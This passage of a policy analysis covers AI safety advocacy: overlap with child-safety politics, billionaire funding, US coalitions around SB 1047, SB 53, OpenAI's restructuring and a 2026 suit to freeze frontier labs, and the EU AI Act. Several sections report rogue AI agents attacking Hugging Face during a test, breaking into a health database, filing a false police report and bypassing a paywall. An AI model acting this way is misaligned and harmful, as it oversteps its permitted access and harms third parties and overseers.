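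Congress gives the two subjects more equal attention. Of the bills that Lau and colleagues list as introduced in July 2026, five deal with the dangers or control of advanced AI and at least four with children or checking users' ages. July was unusual, though, because OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack that month. Introducing a bill also takes little of Congress's time. The House has since voted on protections for children but not on the FRONTIER Act, perhaps only because Republican leaders dislike that bill.

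Pollsters usually ask about the two concerns separately, and both are popular. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbot Bill on Gov. Newsom’s Desk Receives New Wave of Support* claims that Americans support AI safeguards by nine to one, and ARI's May poll found that most Republican voters favoured testing advanced AI before release. It would be more useful to ask whether people would accept a national child-safety law that cancelled state rules on catastrophic risk.

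### What would settle the question

Researchers could compare states where a child-safety bill narrowly passed with states where one narrowly failed. If child-safety campaigns help, the first group should pass more laws on catastrophic risk over the next few years. Simply counting how many sponsors of child-safety bills later support rules on frontier models would mislead, because a politician who distrusts technology companies may support both anyway. Few states regulate frontier models, so the answer could take a long time.

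California may provide earlier evidence. If Adam's Law takes effect, its supporters could ask the legislature to extend the child-safety audits to catastrophic risk. If legislators treated the existing audits as a reason to leave frontier labs alone, that would support the crowding-out theory.

Congress could test the theory more directly by offering a strong Kids Online Safety Act, keeping every state law on children, and cancelling only the state laws on frontier models. Child-safety groups have resisted deals that threatened their own state laws, but that is little evidence of whether they would defend SB 53. The conservative Alliance for a Better Future promises "no preemption without protection", and a deal like this would force it to say whether that includes protection from catastrophic risk.

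## Billionaire funding of AI safety and its effect on trust

A child-safety group may want to know who pays the people asking for its help before it agrees to defend a law like SB 53. A few technology billionaires, some of whom have also owned shares in frontier labs, fund much of the AI safety movement. Critics say that these donors choose what the movement works on, that they profit from the results, and that their money makes anyone who takes it look compromised.

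### Where the money comes from

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, supply most of its money. According to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), the organization has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to causes including global health, animal welfare and AI safety. It also supports effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out which donations do the most good. Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021.

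Jaan Tallinn, who made his fortune from Skype, helped found the Future of Life Institute and invested more than $100 million in over 100 start-ups, including Anthropic and DeepMind. He told Semafor that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care", but that the plan had failed (*The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*). The Estonian business paper Деловые ведомости reported that Anthropic's stock market listing had raised the estimated value of his assets to €15.5 billion (*Состояние Яана Таллинна превысило 15 млрд евро благодаря IPO Anthropic*, 2026).

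Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute digital tokens worth about $665 million in 2021. His fortune came from cryptocurrency, so the institute can campaign against AI labs without relying on money from their shareholders.

Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, invested about $500 million in Anthropic, and his Future Fund promised grants to groups linked to effective altruism. FTX collapsed in 2022, and some of those groups had to return money. Bankman-Fried is serving a 25-year sentence for fraud.

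Anthropic's founders and staff may soon outspend all of these donors. The seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion at the listing price. It was worth about $38 billion in March 2026, according to an estimate in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (Transformer is a news site about AI, and Coefficient is its main funder.) Much of this money may go to causes such as malaria prevention. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

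### Politico's investigations

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published in October 2023, reported that Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon pays technology specialists to work in government and think tanks, and its fellows were working for three senators who led the Senate's work on AI. Another fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI, worked for Senator Blumenthal, who was then planning to require AI companies to obtain licences.

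Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to companies that Congress might regulate. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. One of its senior staff, Luke Muehlhauser, sat on Anthropic's board, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the network would steer Congress away from bias and privacy and towards licences that would protect the existing labs.

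Open Philanthropy replied that its OpenAI grant was for safety work and bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. It also said it played no active part in choosing or placing fellows. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. But Open Philanthropy had said in a 2022 document that it would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", although it also said it valued ideological diversity. Zwetsloot did not say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

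Politico's second investigation, in December, was about RAND, a research institute that advises the government. Open Philanthropy had given RAND $15.5 million that spring for work on AI and biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, belonged to the trust that chooses most of Anthropic's directors. Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts for President Biden's order on AI, particularly its reporting rules for powerful models. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, described these findings in a hostile letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. According to Cruz, a RAND spokesperson said the institute had made only initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND had told Politico in October that its rules prevent any funder from influencing its conclusions.

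Cruz wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies"; its money came mainly from Facebook shares. But the basic story was accurate enough to be damaging. Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune's AI newsletter that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". That was an exaggeration, because Horizon named fellows and their employers on its website.

Open Philanthropy kept funding RAND after the reports. It gave another $2.5 million in 2024 and later added $6 million, which Matheny assigned to RAND's technology policy centre.

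RAND's help in drafting the order didn't stop anti-monopoly groups from welcoming it in their letter to Lael Brainard, sent the same month as Politico's report on RAND. They may not have known about RAND's role, but a reporting rule is equally useful to them whoever wrote the first draft.

### Election money in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025, technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. Super PACs are American political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* names OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz among the donors, who want light regulation of AI. Leading the Future had raised over $100 million by June 2026, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Anthropic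 gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safety rules.

The two sides fought hardest over Alex Bores, co-author of New York's RAISE Act, who ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Newsday (2026) reported that Bores complained this would deter other legislators. Groups with ties to Anthropic spent $19 million supporting him, according to AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*, although other outlets gave different totals. On 23 June he lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher by 39.1 to 35.0 per cent.

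The effect of the AI money is hard to judge because Lasher was the retiring congressman's chosen successor and a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million promoting him. Fortune (2026) reported that by then groups favouring safety rules had spent nearly $28 million on the 2026 elections and their opponents $22 million, and concluded that AI companies were getting very little in return. Leading the Future still had about $50 million at its last reporting deadline, so it could spend more by November.

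### Who pays the critics

The industry's critics depend on rich donors too. Chris Hughes, another Facebook co-founder, helped start the Economic Security Project, which in 2019 launched a $10 million fund for anti-monopoly work. Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, has supported the American Economic Liberties Project and the Tech Oversight Project. Some of these groups refuse corporate money, but that doesn't rule out donations from people who became rich from technology companies.

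In November 2023, ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar Network, pledged more than $200 million for work on AI in the public interest. Open Philanthropy had already given nearly half that much to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology alone. Raji had a point when she told Politico that the civil-rights and consumer groups were less organised and had far less money.

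The anti-monopoly movement has also had its own disputes over donor influence. In 2017 the think tank New America parted with Barry Lynn and his team after he praised a European fine against Google. Google and its former chief executive, Eric Schmidt, had given New America more than $21 million. New America denied that Google was responsible, and Lynn's team became the independent Open Markets Institute. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how the privacy group EPIC later objected when Schmidt's philanthropy indirectly paid staff in the White House science office. These critics were therefore applying an old suspicion of donors to Open Philanthropy, not a special standard for AI safety.

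Omidyar Network is the clearest example of a funder on both sides because it has also supported Encode. Safety researchers saw it early on as a possible ally. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott of RAND emailed several of its members a proposal for licensing advanced AI, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff. He asked them to keep it "off the public internet", and Politico reported on it six months later.

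### Do donors choose the agenda?

There is good evidence that billionaire funders influence the AI safety field. Coefficient acknowledged in October 2025 that it holds "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety, and urged other donors to correct its blind spots. When it declines to fund a kind of work, people who want to do that work have few other places to go for money. Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, says Coefficient won't fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". A funder might also refuse because it thinks protests don't work, so the refusal alone doesn't prove her explanation.

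It is harder to show that donors tell researchers what to conclude. The Washington Examiner obtained records of how Matheny, then a White House official, hired Ben Buchanan from the Georgetown centre (*Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, 2026). Buchanan later helped design limits on exporting advanced chips to China, which Anthropic supported. He told the newspaper that he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The article concedes that donors often pay people who already agree with them.

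Funding still affects policy, because officials hear more from experts whose views attract it. Foundations that pay for research on monopoly have the same effect, although no single foundation appears to dominate funding in that field as Coefficient does in AI safety.

### Do donors profit?

The crudest version of this charge, that donors spread fear to enrich themselves, fits the facts poorly. Moskovitz promised in 2023 to spend any returns from Anthropic on philanthropy, and in 2025 he and Tuna moved their stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, into a nonprofit. Tallinn has far more to lose, but in December 2026 he told the BBC that AI training should stop (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*). A moratorium would probably lower the value of his Anthropic shares. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark also objected in June 2023 to the licensing that critics expected to protect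 the company, saying it "looks like picking winners".

A stronger version of the charge is that charities hoping for money from Anthropic's founders have a reason to want the company to do well, even if nobody connected with those charities gains personally. A 10 per cent fall in Anthropic's share price would reduce the value of the founders' pledge by about $11 billion, which is more than Coefficient has given away in its history.

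This matters most for groups that inspect the labs. Coefficient gave Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, about $36 million in November 2025. The following summer, Redwood's chief scientist and two researchers from METR, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that future grants may depend on AI share prices. A crash could therefore cut funding for these inspections just when labs were under pressure to spend less on safety.

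Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, has written that its employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might review its safety claims. Reviewers who expect such gifts would know which findings were unwelcome without being told. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, responded to a related suspicion in Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, saying, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." That was true of its past funding, but Coefficient now invites other wealthy donors to contribute, and Anthropic's staff are obvious candidates.

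### Does the money make allies look compromised?

Bores is the best example. Investors in OpenAI spent millions against him because they disliked his law, but rivals in a televised debate attacked his industry backing and argued that his AI proposals would favour technology firms, according to Particle's *AI Money Floods NY‑12 Primary as Candidates Clash*. An antitrust group that joined a campaign paid for by Anthropic's shareholders could expect similar attacks. Some critics distrust the donors themselves. In *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026), a technology writer complained that Wall Street was making "some very weird people very wealthy".

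Attacks from rivals and journalists don't show how many potential allies stayed away. Public Citizen and the Tech Oversight Project signed the Pro-Human declaration even though a lab investor helped found the institute that organised it. They may have cared more about the text or the institute's long record of opposing the labs than about the investor's role.

Disclosure has restored only a little trust. Horizon named its fellows publicly, and reporters used that information against it. Moskovitz and Tuna gave up personal profit from Anthropic, but did not name the nonprofit that received their shares, so outsiders can't easily check who benefits. Secrecy has probably done more damage, though. For example, Alstott's licensing proposal would have been less newsworthy if he had published it.

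Refusing money is more convincing. METR does not accept donations from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, also refuses personal gifts from employees of frontier labs. Epoch AI, by contrast, accepts money from large labs, and in March 2026 the Center for AI Safety had no published policy on gifts from lab employees.

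Even a strict policy may miss money that arrives indirectly. An Anthropic executive could give to one of Coefficient's pooled funds, which could then support a group that would have refused a direct donation from that executive. Safety groups that want to work with critics of Big Tech could avoid this by asking foundations for the original source of each grant. They could also pay for joint campaigns with money that has no connection to lab shares, such as Buterin's gift or grants from Omidyar Network.

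## Joint campaigns in the United States and where they failed

A campaign with clean funding still needs partners who want the same law or ruling to win. Since 2024, AI safety groups have worked with economic-justice, consumer and child-safety groups on two California bills, a dispute over OpenAI's ownership, and a lawsuit against five AI companies. In July 2025, critics of the industry formed a much larger coalition, but its member list includes no AI safety groups.

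### SB 1047 and SB 53

In California, an outside group can sponsor a bill by helping a legislator write it and organising support. SB 1047, the 2024 bill from the San Francisco state senator Scott Wiener, had three main sponsors. Two of them, Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, worked on AI safety. The third, Economic Security California Action, was the state lobbying arm of the Economic Security Project, which campaigns against monopoly and for guaranteed incomes.

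The safety groups wanted developers to test their most powerful models and hold back dangerous ones. Economic Security California Action wanted the state to build computing power that universities and small companies could use. Wiener put both in one bill, so CalCompute, the plan for a public computing cluster, would pass or fail with the safety rules. As introduced, the bill would also have required companies selling access to the largest models or computing clusters to publish uniform prices, the kind of rule Narechania and Sitaraman favor.

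The sponsors could work together under this arrangement without agreeing about extinction. A legislator who doubted that AI could kill millions of people might still vote for public computing, and one who cared only about bioweapons had little reason to object to it. Unions also joined, and SAG-AFTRA, which represents actors, urged Governor Newsom to sign the bill.

Supporters of SB 1047 could cite opposition from OpenAI, Google and Meta as evidence that the bill would restrain Big Tech. Opposition from start-up advocates was more awkward, because they are often the anti-monopoly movement's best witnesses. Y Combinator, which trains and funds young companies, had hired Luther Lowe as its head of public policy after he spent more than a decade at Yelp, much of it fighting Google. In June 2024, Y Combinator and more than 100 founders came out against the bill. They argued that the law should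 punish people who misuse a model, not its developer, and that the bill's shutdown requirement would discourage open models. A month later, Lina Khan spoke at a Y Combinator event and praised open-weight models as a way for small firms to compete.

A founder can hold both positions without contradiction. If she builds a product on Llama, the model family that Meta lets people download, she needs Google not to bury her product in search results and Meta to keep releasing its models. She opposes the largest companies on antitrust but shares Meta's interest in open models. SB 1047's size thresholds exempted her company, but they gave her no assurance that Meta would keep releasing its models.

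Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was in a similar position. The Open Markets Institute's *Open Markets Demands a People’s AI Action Plan* describes a roadmap the institute wrote with Mozilla for using competition policy to keep AI open. But Mozilla joined Hugging Face in criticising SB 1047 for its likely effect on open-source developers.

In August, Wiener dropped a proposed new agency and the threat of perjury charges for developers who lied about safety, and he narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before a model had caused harm. Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress still opposed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The sponsors stayed together to the end, but they lost partly because start-ups, which CalCompute was meant to help, told the governor that the rest of the bill would hurt them.

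Wiener built SB 53 in a different order, starting in early 2025 with only one item for each side, CalCompute and protection for lab employees who report dangers. He added the rules on safety plans and incidents in July, after Newsom's own expert commission had reported. Encode and Economic Security California Action were sponsors again, this time with the Secure AI Project. Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

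Both sides got less than they wanted from SB 53. The safety groups lost the shutdown requirement and outside audits, while Economic Security California Action won a plan for a public computing cluster but no money to build it. The bill applied its full duties only to developers above a revenue threshold, which addressed much of the start-ups' complaint about cost, and it had no shutdown rule to worry developers of open models. It is hard to say how much these changes mattered, since Anthropic's endorsement and the commission's report also made it easier for Newsom to sign.

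A lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI now threatens this kind of law. xAI argues that a California law requiring developers to disclose information about their training data violates the First Amendment. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that the lower court applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires the state to have a valid interest in the information. California says consumers need accurate information to choose what to buy. The state wants the appeal judges to apply a more lenient test, which would also make other disclosure laws easier to defend.

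SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law, so its supporters have reason to worry. But a safety plan informs the public about a danger to everyone, including people who never buy the product, and a court might consider that a stronger interest than helping shoppers.

A wider group defended the training-data law than sponsored SB 53. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, organised a brief whose supporters included Encode, the privacy group EPIC, the children's groups Fairplay and Heat Initiative, and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, according to 01net's *Legal Nonprofit LASST and Broad Coalition Defend the Public’s Right to Know*. Groups can more easily agree to defend an existing law than to write one, because the text is already settled.

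### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a duty to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, and later raised money through a company it controlled. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to turn the company into a public benefit corporation, which can pursue a public purpose as well as profit. Under the plan, the nonprofit would receive shares in the company but lose control of it.

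The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities' assets, so either could challenge the plan in court. Critics could therefore appeal to these two officials and didn't need a new law. In January 2024, Public Citizen had already asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to investigate whether OpenAI still deserved its nonprofit status.

Two groups of critics wrote to the attorneys general in April 2025. EyesOnOpenAI was a coalition of more than 50 organisations, mostly Californian charities, community groups and unions. Not For Private Gain was closer to the AI safety movement, and its signatories included former OpenAI employees and Geoffrey Hinton.

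EyesOnOpenAI and Not For Private Gain both opposed OpenAI's restructuring plan but disagreed about what the public stood to lose. EyesOnOpenAI objected to a charity's wealth passing into private hands, and wanted an independent organisation to receive the full value of that wealth and spend it on the public. Not For Private Gain argued that the nonprofit's control over OpenAI mattered more than any payment, because the nonprofit could use that control, but not money, to stop a dangerous model.

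A foundation can't easily be independent of OpenAI and also control it. An independent foundation could criticise OpenAI freely and spend its money as it liked, but it couldn't block a release. A foundation that controls OpenAI can block a release, but doing so makes it poorer if most of its wealth is in OpenAI shares.

In May OpenAI said the nonprofit would keep control after all, and credited discussions with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. The details were still unsettled, and critics kept pressing the company. In June the Midas Project, a small watchdog that checks whether AI companies keep their safety promises, published *The OpenAI Files* with the Tech Oversight Project. The website collected public evidence about the restructuring, Sam Altman's honesty, conflicts of interest and OpenAI's approach to safety.

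*The OpenAI Files* was a joint project that needed little agreement on theory. Someone worried about catastrophe could read a broken safety promise as a sign that OpenAI would be careless with a more powerful system, while someone worried about corporate power could read it as a sign that the company thought rules didn't apply to it. Both would conclude that the attorneys general should impose conditions.

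OpenAI responded aggressively to some of its critics. While Musk was suing to stop its restructuring, OpenAI's lawyers subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits, including Encode, the Midas Project, the Future of Life Institute, the San Francisco Foundation and Ekō, a group that campaigns against corporate abuses. OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was funding or directing them. Encode had filed a brief in Musk's case, so it was reasonable to ask about its relationship with him. But Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a demand that also covered private messages about SB 53, which had nothing to do with Musk's claims.

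A subpoena costs OpenAI little but can take up weeks of a small group's time. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said the subpoena also made insurance hard to get. The subpoenas gave a local charitable foundation and an AI safety group a shared grievance. They also showed how easily a company can use a billionaire's possible involvement to discredit everyone who agrees with him.

On 28 October 2025 the attorneys general allowed the restructuring to proceed on conditions:

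- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not the shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the foundation can require precautions, up to halting the release of a model.
- The foundation received about 26 per cent of the company, then worth roughly $130 billion.

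The safety side got more of what it had asked for. EyesOnOpenAI's members had wanted an independent foundation, but the one they got, though very rich, had nearly the same directors as the company. At the valuation on the day of the deal, a 10 per cent fall in OpenAI's value would have cost the foundation $13 billion. Robert Weissman, Public Citizen's co-president, doubted that the foundation's control of the company meant much, since the nonprofit had shown little sign of restraining it after Altman's return in 2023.

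Later events gave Weissman's doubts some support. Nine months after the deal, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so there was no release for the committee to halt. The committee could have demanded better containment beforehand, but only if it had known how poor the containment was. The conditions still matter because without them the directors would have no clear duty to put safety ahead of shareholders, and the attorneys general would have less to enforce.

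### The People's AI Action Plan

In July 2025, three weeks after the Senate rejected a federal ban on state AI laws, more than 90 organisations launched a People's AI Action Plan to rival the White House's forthcoming plan. They said Trump's plan would serve technology companies at the expense of workers, families and the environment, according to the AI Now Institute.

The coalition's broad aims were public well-being, shared prosperity, a sustainable future and security for all. It had no common set of bills. Instead, members would contribute their own proposals on subjects such as labour, climate and immigration. The Open Markets Institute, for example, supplied its joint roadmap with Mozilla. The roadmap made the movement's usual demands for structural separation and equal access, and also called for breaking up exclusive AI partnerships.

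The launch announcement lists 88 members, including the American Economic Liberties Project, the Open Markets Institute and the AI Now Institute, along with unions, environmental groups and civil-rights organisations. It does not list Encode, the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety, the Midas Project or the Alliance for Secure AI.

The list is incomplete. It has fewer than the "90+" organisations claimed in the announcement, and it leaves out National Nurses United, although the union's president is quoted in support. Some safety groups may not have been invited, and others may have joined later. Even so, a list this long is unlikely to have left out every well-known AI safety group by accident.

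Safety groups' existing partners did join. They included Economic Security California, an affiliate of the group then working with Encode on SB 53, and the Tech Oversight Project, which had published *The OpenAI Files* with the Midas Project a month earlier. Public Citizen and Ekō, two other critics of OpenAI's restructuring, also joined. These groups were evidently willing to work with the safety movement on a particular bill or company, but that cooperation did not extend to a general programme for AI.

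The coalition's mission statement suggests why. It covers jobs, schools, children's online safety, clean air and monopolies, and doesn't mention bioweapons or loss of control. The coalition condemns "unsafe AI technologies", but its examples are systems that companies have put into schools, workplaces and hospitals, or that officials use in immigration and policing. An AI safety group could have supported nearly all of this, but none of it addressed the danger the group was founded to prevent.

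Safety groups also had something to gain from the White House. Trump's plan, released on 23 July, was mostly about building faster and removing rules, but it also recommended research into how AI systems work, government testing of frontier models for national security risks, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which could be used to make a pathogen. A group hoping to influence those programmes might have hesitated to join a coalition that rejected the plan as a gift to industry.

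The coalition didn't stop the White House plan and could hardly have expected to, since it launched only a day or two before. It did show that the industry's critics could quickly assemble unions, environmentalists and antitrust specialists. But its statement of values contained nothing legislators could vote on, and because the members had separate proposals, they had little reason to work on each other's.

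### The suit to stop frontier development

The lawsuit of 12 November 2026 went much further than the earlier campaigns. Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a state court in San Francisco. Former New Jersey attorney general Matthew Platkin leads their legal team, which includes Tyler Whitmer of LASST, who had helped organise Not For Private Gain. The defendants include the OpenAI Foundation, whose control over the company Whitmer had fought to preserve.

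Child-safety groups usually bring their own issue to a coalition and ask AI safety groups to support it. Here the Heat Initiative supported the AI safety groups' issue instead. The complaint from the Irreplaceable Education Fund and its partners opens with cyberattacks, bioweapons and the possible death of everyone on Earth. After describing the Hugging Face attack, it lists agents that tried to hack a university's digital library, entered an Australian government health database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts.

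#### What the plaintiffs claim

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that are unlawful or unfair. For a practice to be unlawful, it usually has to break some other law, and the plaintiffs argue that the labs are creating a public nuisance. They object to five practices, which Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) sets out:

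- getting AI systems to improve themselves repeatedly
- trying to build general intelligence or superintelligence
- deploying powerful models that could cause a catastrophe
- deploying agents that break into other people's computers
- deploying AI that its developers may be unable to contain

The fourth is the easiest to call unlawful, because hacking is already a crime when a person does it. The second is the hardest, because no law forbids a company from developing general intelligence. A judge could accept the claim about hacking and reject the rest.

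The evidence also varies between companies. All the incidents at the start of the complaint involve OpenAI or Anthropic. Against Meta, the plaintiffs quote Mark Zuckerberg saying that superhuman AI raises "many important concerns", which is milder than Musk's remark about "civilization destruction". Meta's lawyers will probably argue that a judge can't halt their client's work because of what a competitor's agents did.

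#### Why they say they can sue

Since 2004, a private plaintiff under this law has had to show that it lost money or property because of the practice, which keeps people from suing businesses over conduct that never affected them. Swenson reports that the four nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with harms the companies' models could cause.

California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023, in *California Medical Association v. Aetna*. A doctors' association said its staff had spent more than 200 hours responding to an insurer's policy. The court held that this time could count as a loss of money, as long as the association was responding to a threat to its mission and wasn't simply preparing to sue. Federal courts have become stricter about such claims, which gave the nonprofits a good reason to choose a state court.

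Some plaintiffs may have trouble meeting this test. The Alliance for Secure AI normally works on AI risk, so the companies could ask what other work it gave up. The Heat Initiative clearly had other work, but it would need to connect rogue agents to its mission of protecting children. Public Citizen has the easiest case because it works on many subjects and protects consumers generally. If one plaintiff qualifies, the suit can probably continue.

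As attorney general, Bonta can enforce the Unfair Competition Law without showing that he lost anything. The suit he filed against OpenAI four days later is also narrower, since it concerns one company and an attack that has already happened.

#### What the court would order

The plaintiffs want the court to stop the five companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best as of 12 November 2026. The freeze would last until safety guardrails and public accountability were in place, according to Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* (2026). The plaintiffs also want to prohibit AI from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable AI. *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) ranks this among the most consequential technology interventions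 ever requested of a court.

A judge would have to decide what "more capable" means. The order might bar OpenAI from training a model that was better at translating medical records but no better at hacking. It might also bar a model that was better at noticing its own mistakes, even if this made it safer. The research ban has a similar difficulty. Engineers already rely on AI to write code, so someone would have to decide whether the AI was helping with research or directing it.

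Other governments have asked for orders that would be easier to apply. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), Florida asked a judge in September to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and in October eight states sought to bar self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they are aligned with human values. After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The company didn't say the request was the reason, but the pending motion may already have had more effect than a final judgment that could take years.

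#### The legal obstacles

Courts are reluctant to prohibit something to prevent harm that hasn't happened yet. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* asked lawyers whether anyone could sue before an AI disaster, and they answered "not so fast". The plaintiffs can reasonably reply that some harm has already occurred and that money paid after a catastrophe would be a poor remedy. On the second point, they cite Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

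Hetzscholdt accepts that the evidence of danger is substantial, but thinks the plaintiffs treat an incomplete understanding of AI as if it meant having no control over it. Nobody can predict exactly how an aircraft or a drug will behave either, and society allows both because people can assess and limit the risks. The comparison also helps the plaintiffs, since aircraft and drug companies must satisfy a regulator before they sell anything. But it is a better argument for creating an AI regulator than for asking a judge to regulate AI.

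California judges can decline a case under the Unfair Competition Law if it would require them to decide complex economic policy that belongs to legislators or an agency. An appeals court did so in 2001 in a dispute over how a health insurer paid hospitals. Freezing the work of five of the world's leading AI developers would be a much larger decision.

The companies can also cite SB 53 in their defense, a law that the safety movement worked for two years to pass. California's Supreme Court held in 1999 that plaintiffs can't use the Unfair Competition Law to attack conduct that the legislature has clearly permitted. SB 53 regulates frontier development without banning it, which suggests that legislators expected it to continue. The plaintiffs can answer that regulating an activity doesn't make every form of it lawful, and they are probably right that SB 53 falls short of clear permission.

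An order would bind only the five defendants. This is a serious weakness in a safety measure, because a Chinese lab or a well-funded newcomer could overtake them. An anti-monopoly advocate might see that possibility as an advantage, but no anti-monopoly organisation joined as a plaintiff.

The suit also complicates the antitrust case that consumers brought in September, which accuses four of the same companies of agreeing to slow down. Obeying a court order to stop would not be a conspiracy, but if all five companies settled by promising to slow down together, consumers might call the settlement another illegal agreement.

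Bot Mutiny found no ruling and no formal response from any defendant the day after the nonprofits filed. The companies will probably first ask the court to dismiss the case. The judge's decision on standing could matter even if the plaintiffs never get their freeze. If a consumer group can sue because rogue agents forced it to change its plans, many other organisations could use the same argument.

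### How the campaigns compare

| Campaign | What the partners wanted | Result | Where it broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Safety groups: testing and shutdown rules. Economic Security California Action: public computing | Newsom vetoed it | Start-up advocates and Mozilla objected to its effect on open models |
| SB 53, 2025 | The same, with whistleblower protection | Newsom signed it | The sponsors stayed together but gave up audits and had no money for CalCompute |
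| OpenAI's restructuring, 2024–25 | Safety advocates: nonprofit control. Charities and unions: independent use of the nonprofit's wealth | The nonprofit kept formal control, with safety conditions | The deal favoured control over independence |
| People's AI Action Plan, 2025 | Unions, civil-rights, environmental and anti-monopoly groups: an alternative to Trump's plan | A public statement, with no change in federal policy | No AI safety group on the published list |
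| Suit against five labs, 2026 | Consumer, child-safety and AI safety groups: a freeze on more capable models | No ruling yet | No anti-monopoly plaintiff, and doubtful legal grounds for so broad an order |

In both successes, the campaigners addressed officials who could give them part of what they wanted, and the partners could ask for different things without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is. Both campaigns also had help from outside the coalition. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and Musk's lawsuit pressured OpenAI while the attorneys general were negotiating. With so few cases, nobody can tell how much the alliances contributed.

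Most of the partners were economic-justice, consumer and child-safety groups. The Open Markets Institute and the American Economic Liberties Project, which know most about monopoly, joined the People's AI Action Plan but didn't sponsor either California bill, publish *The OpenAI Files* or join the November suit. The safety movement has worked more successfully with people who want a particular company to behave better than with people who want to break it up.

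## European consumer and watchdog groups in the AI Act fight

European campaigners had a larger target than these American campaigners did. The European Union's AI Act covers hiring software and police surveillance as well as frontier models, so consumer, digital-rights and AI safety groups all had a stake in the same text.

BEUC is a federation of national consumer organisations. EDRi (European Digital Rights) is a network of groups that campaign on privacy and surveillance. Corporate Europe Observatory tracks corporate lobbying in Brussels. The best-known AI safety group involved was the Future of Life Institute.

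### The letter of October 2022

In 2021, the European Commission proposed an Act that would ban a few uses of AI, regulate "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants, and leave most others alone. A general-purpose model, which can do many tasks, has no single use to classify. A company that built a hiring tool on OpenAI's model would have had to comply with the Act, but OpenAI might not have.

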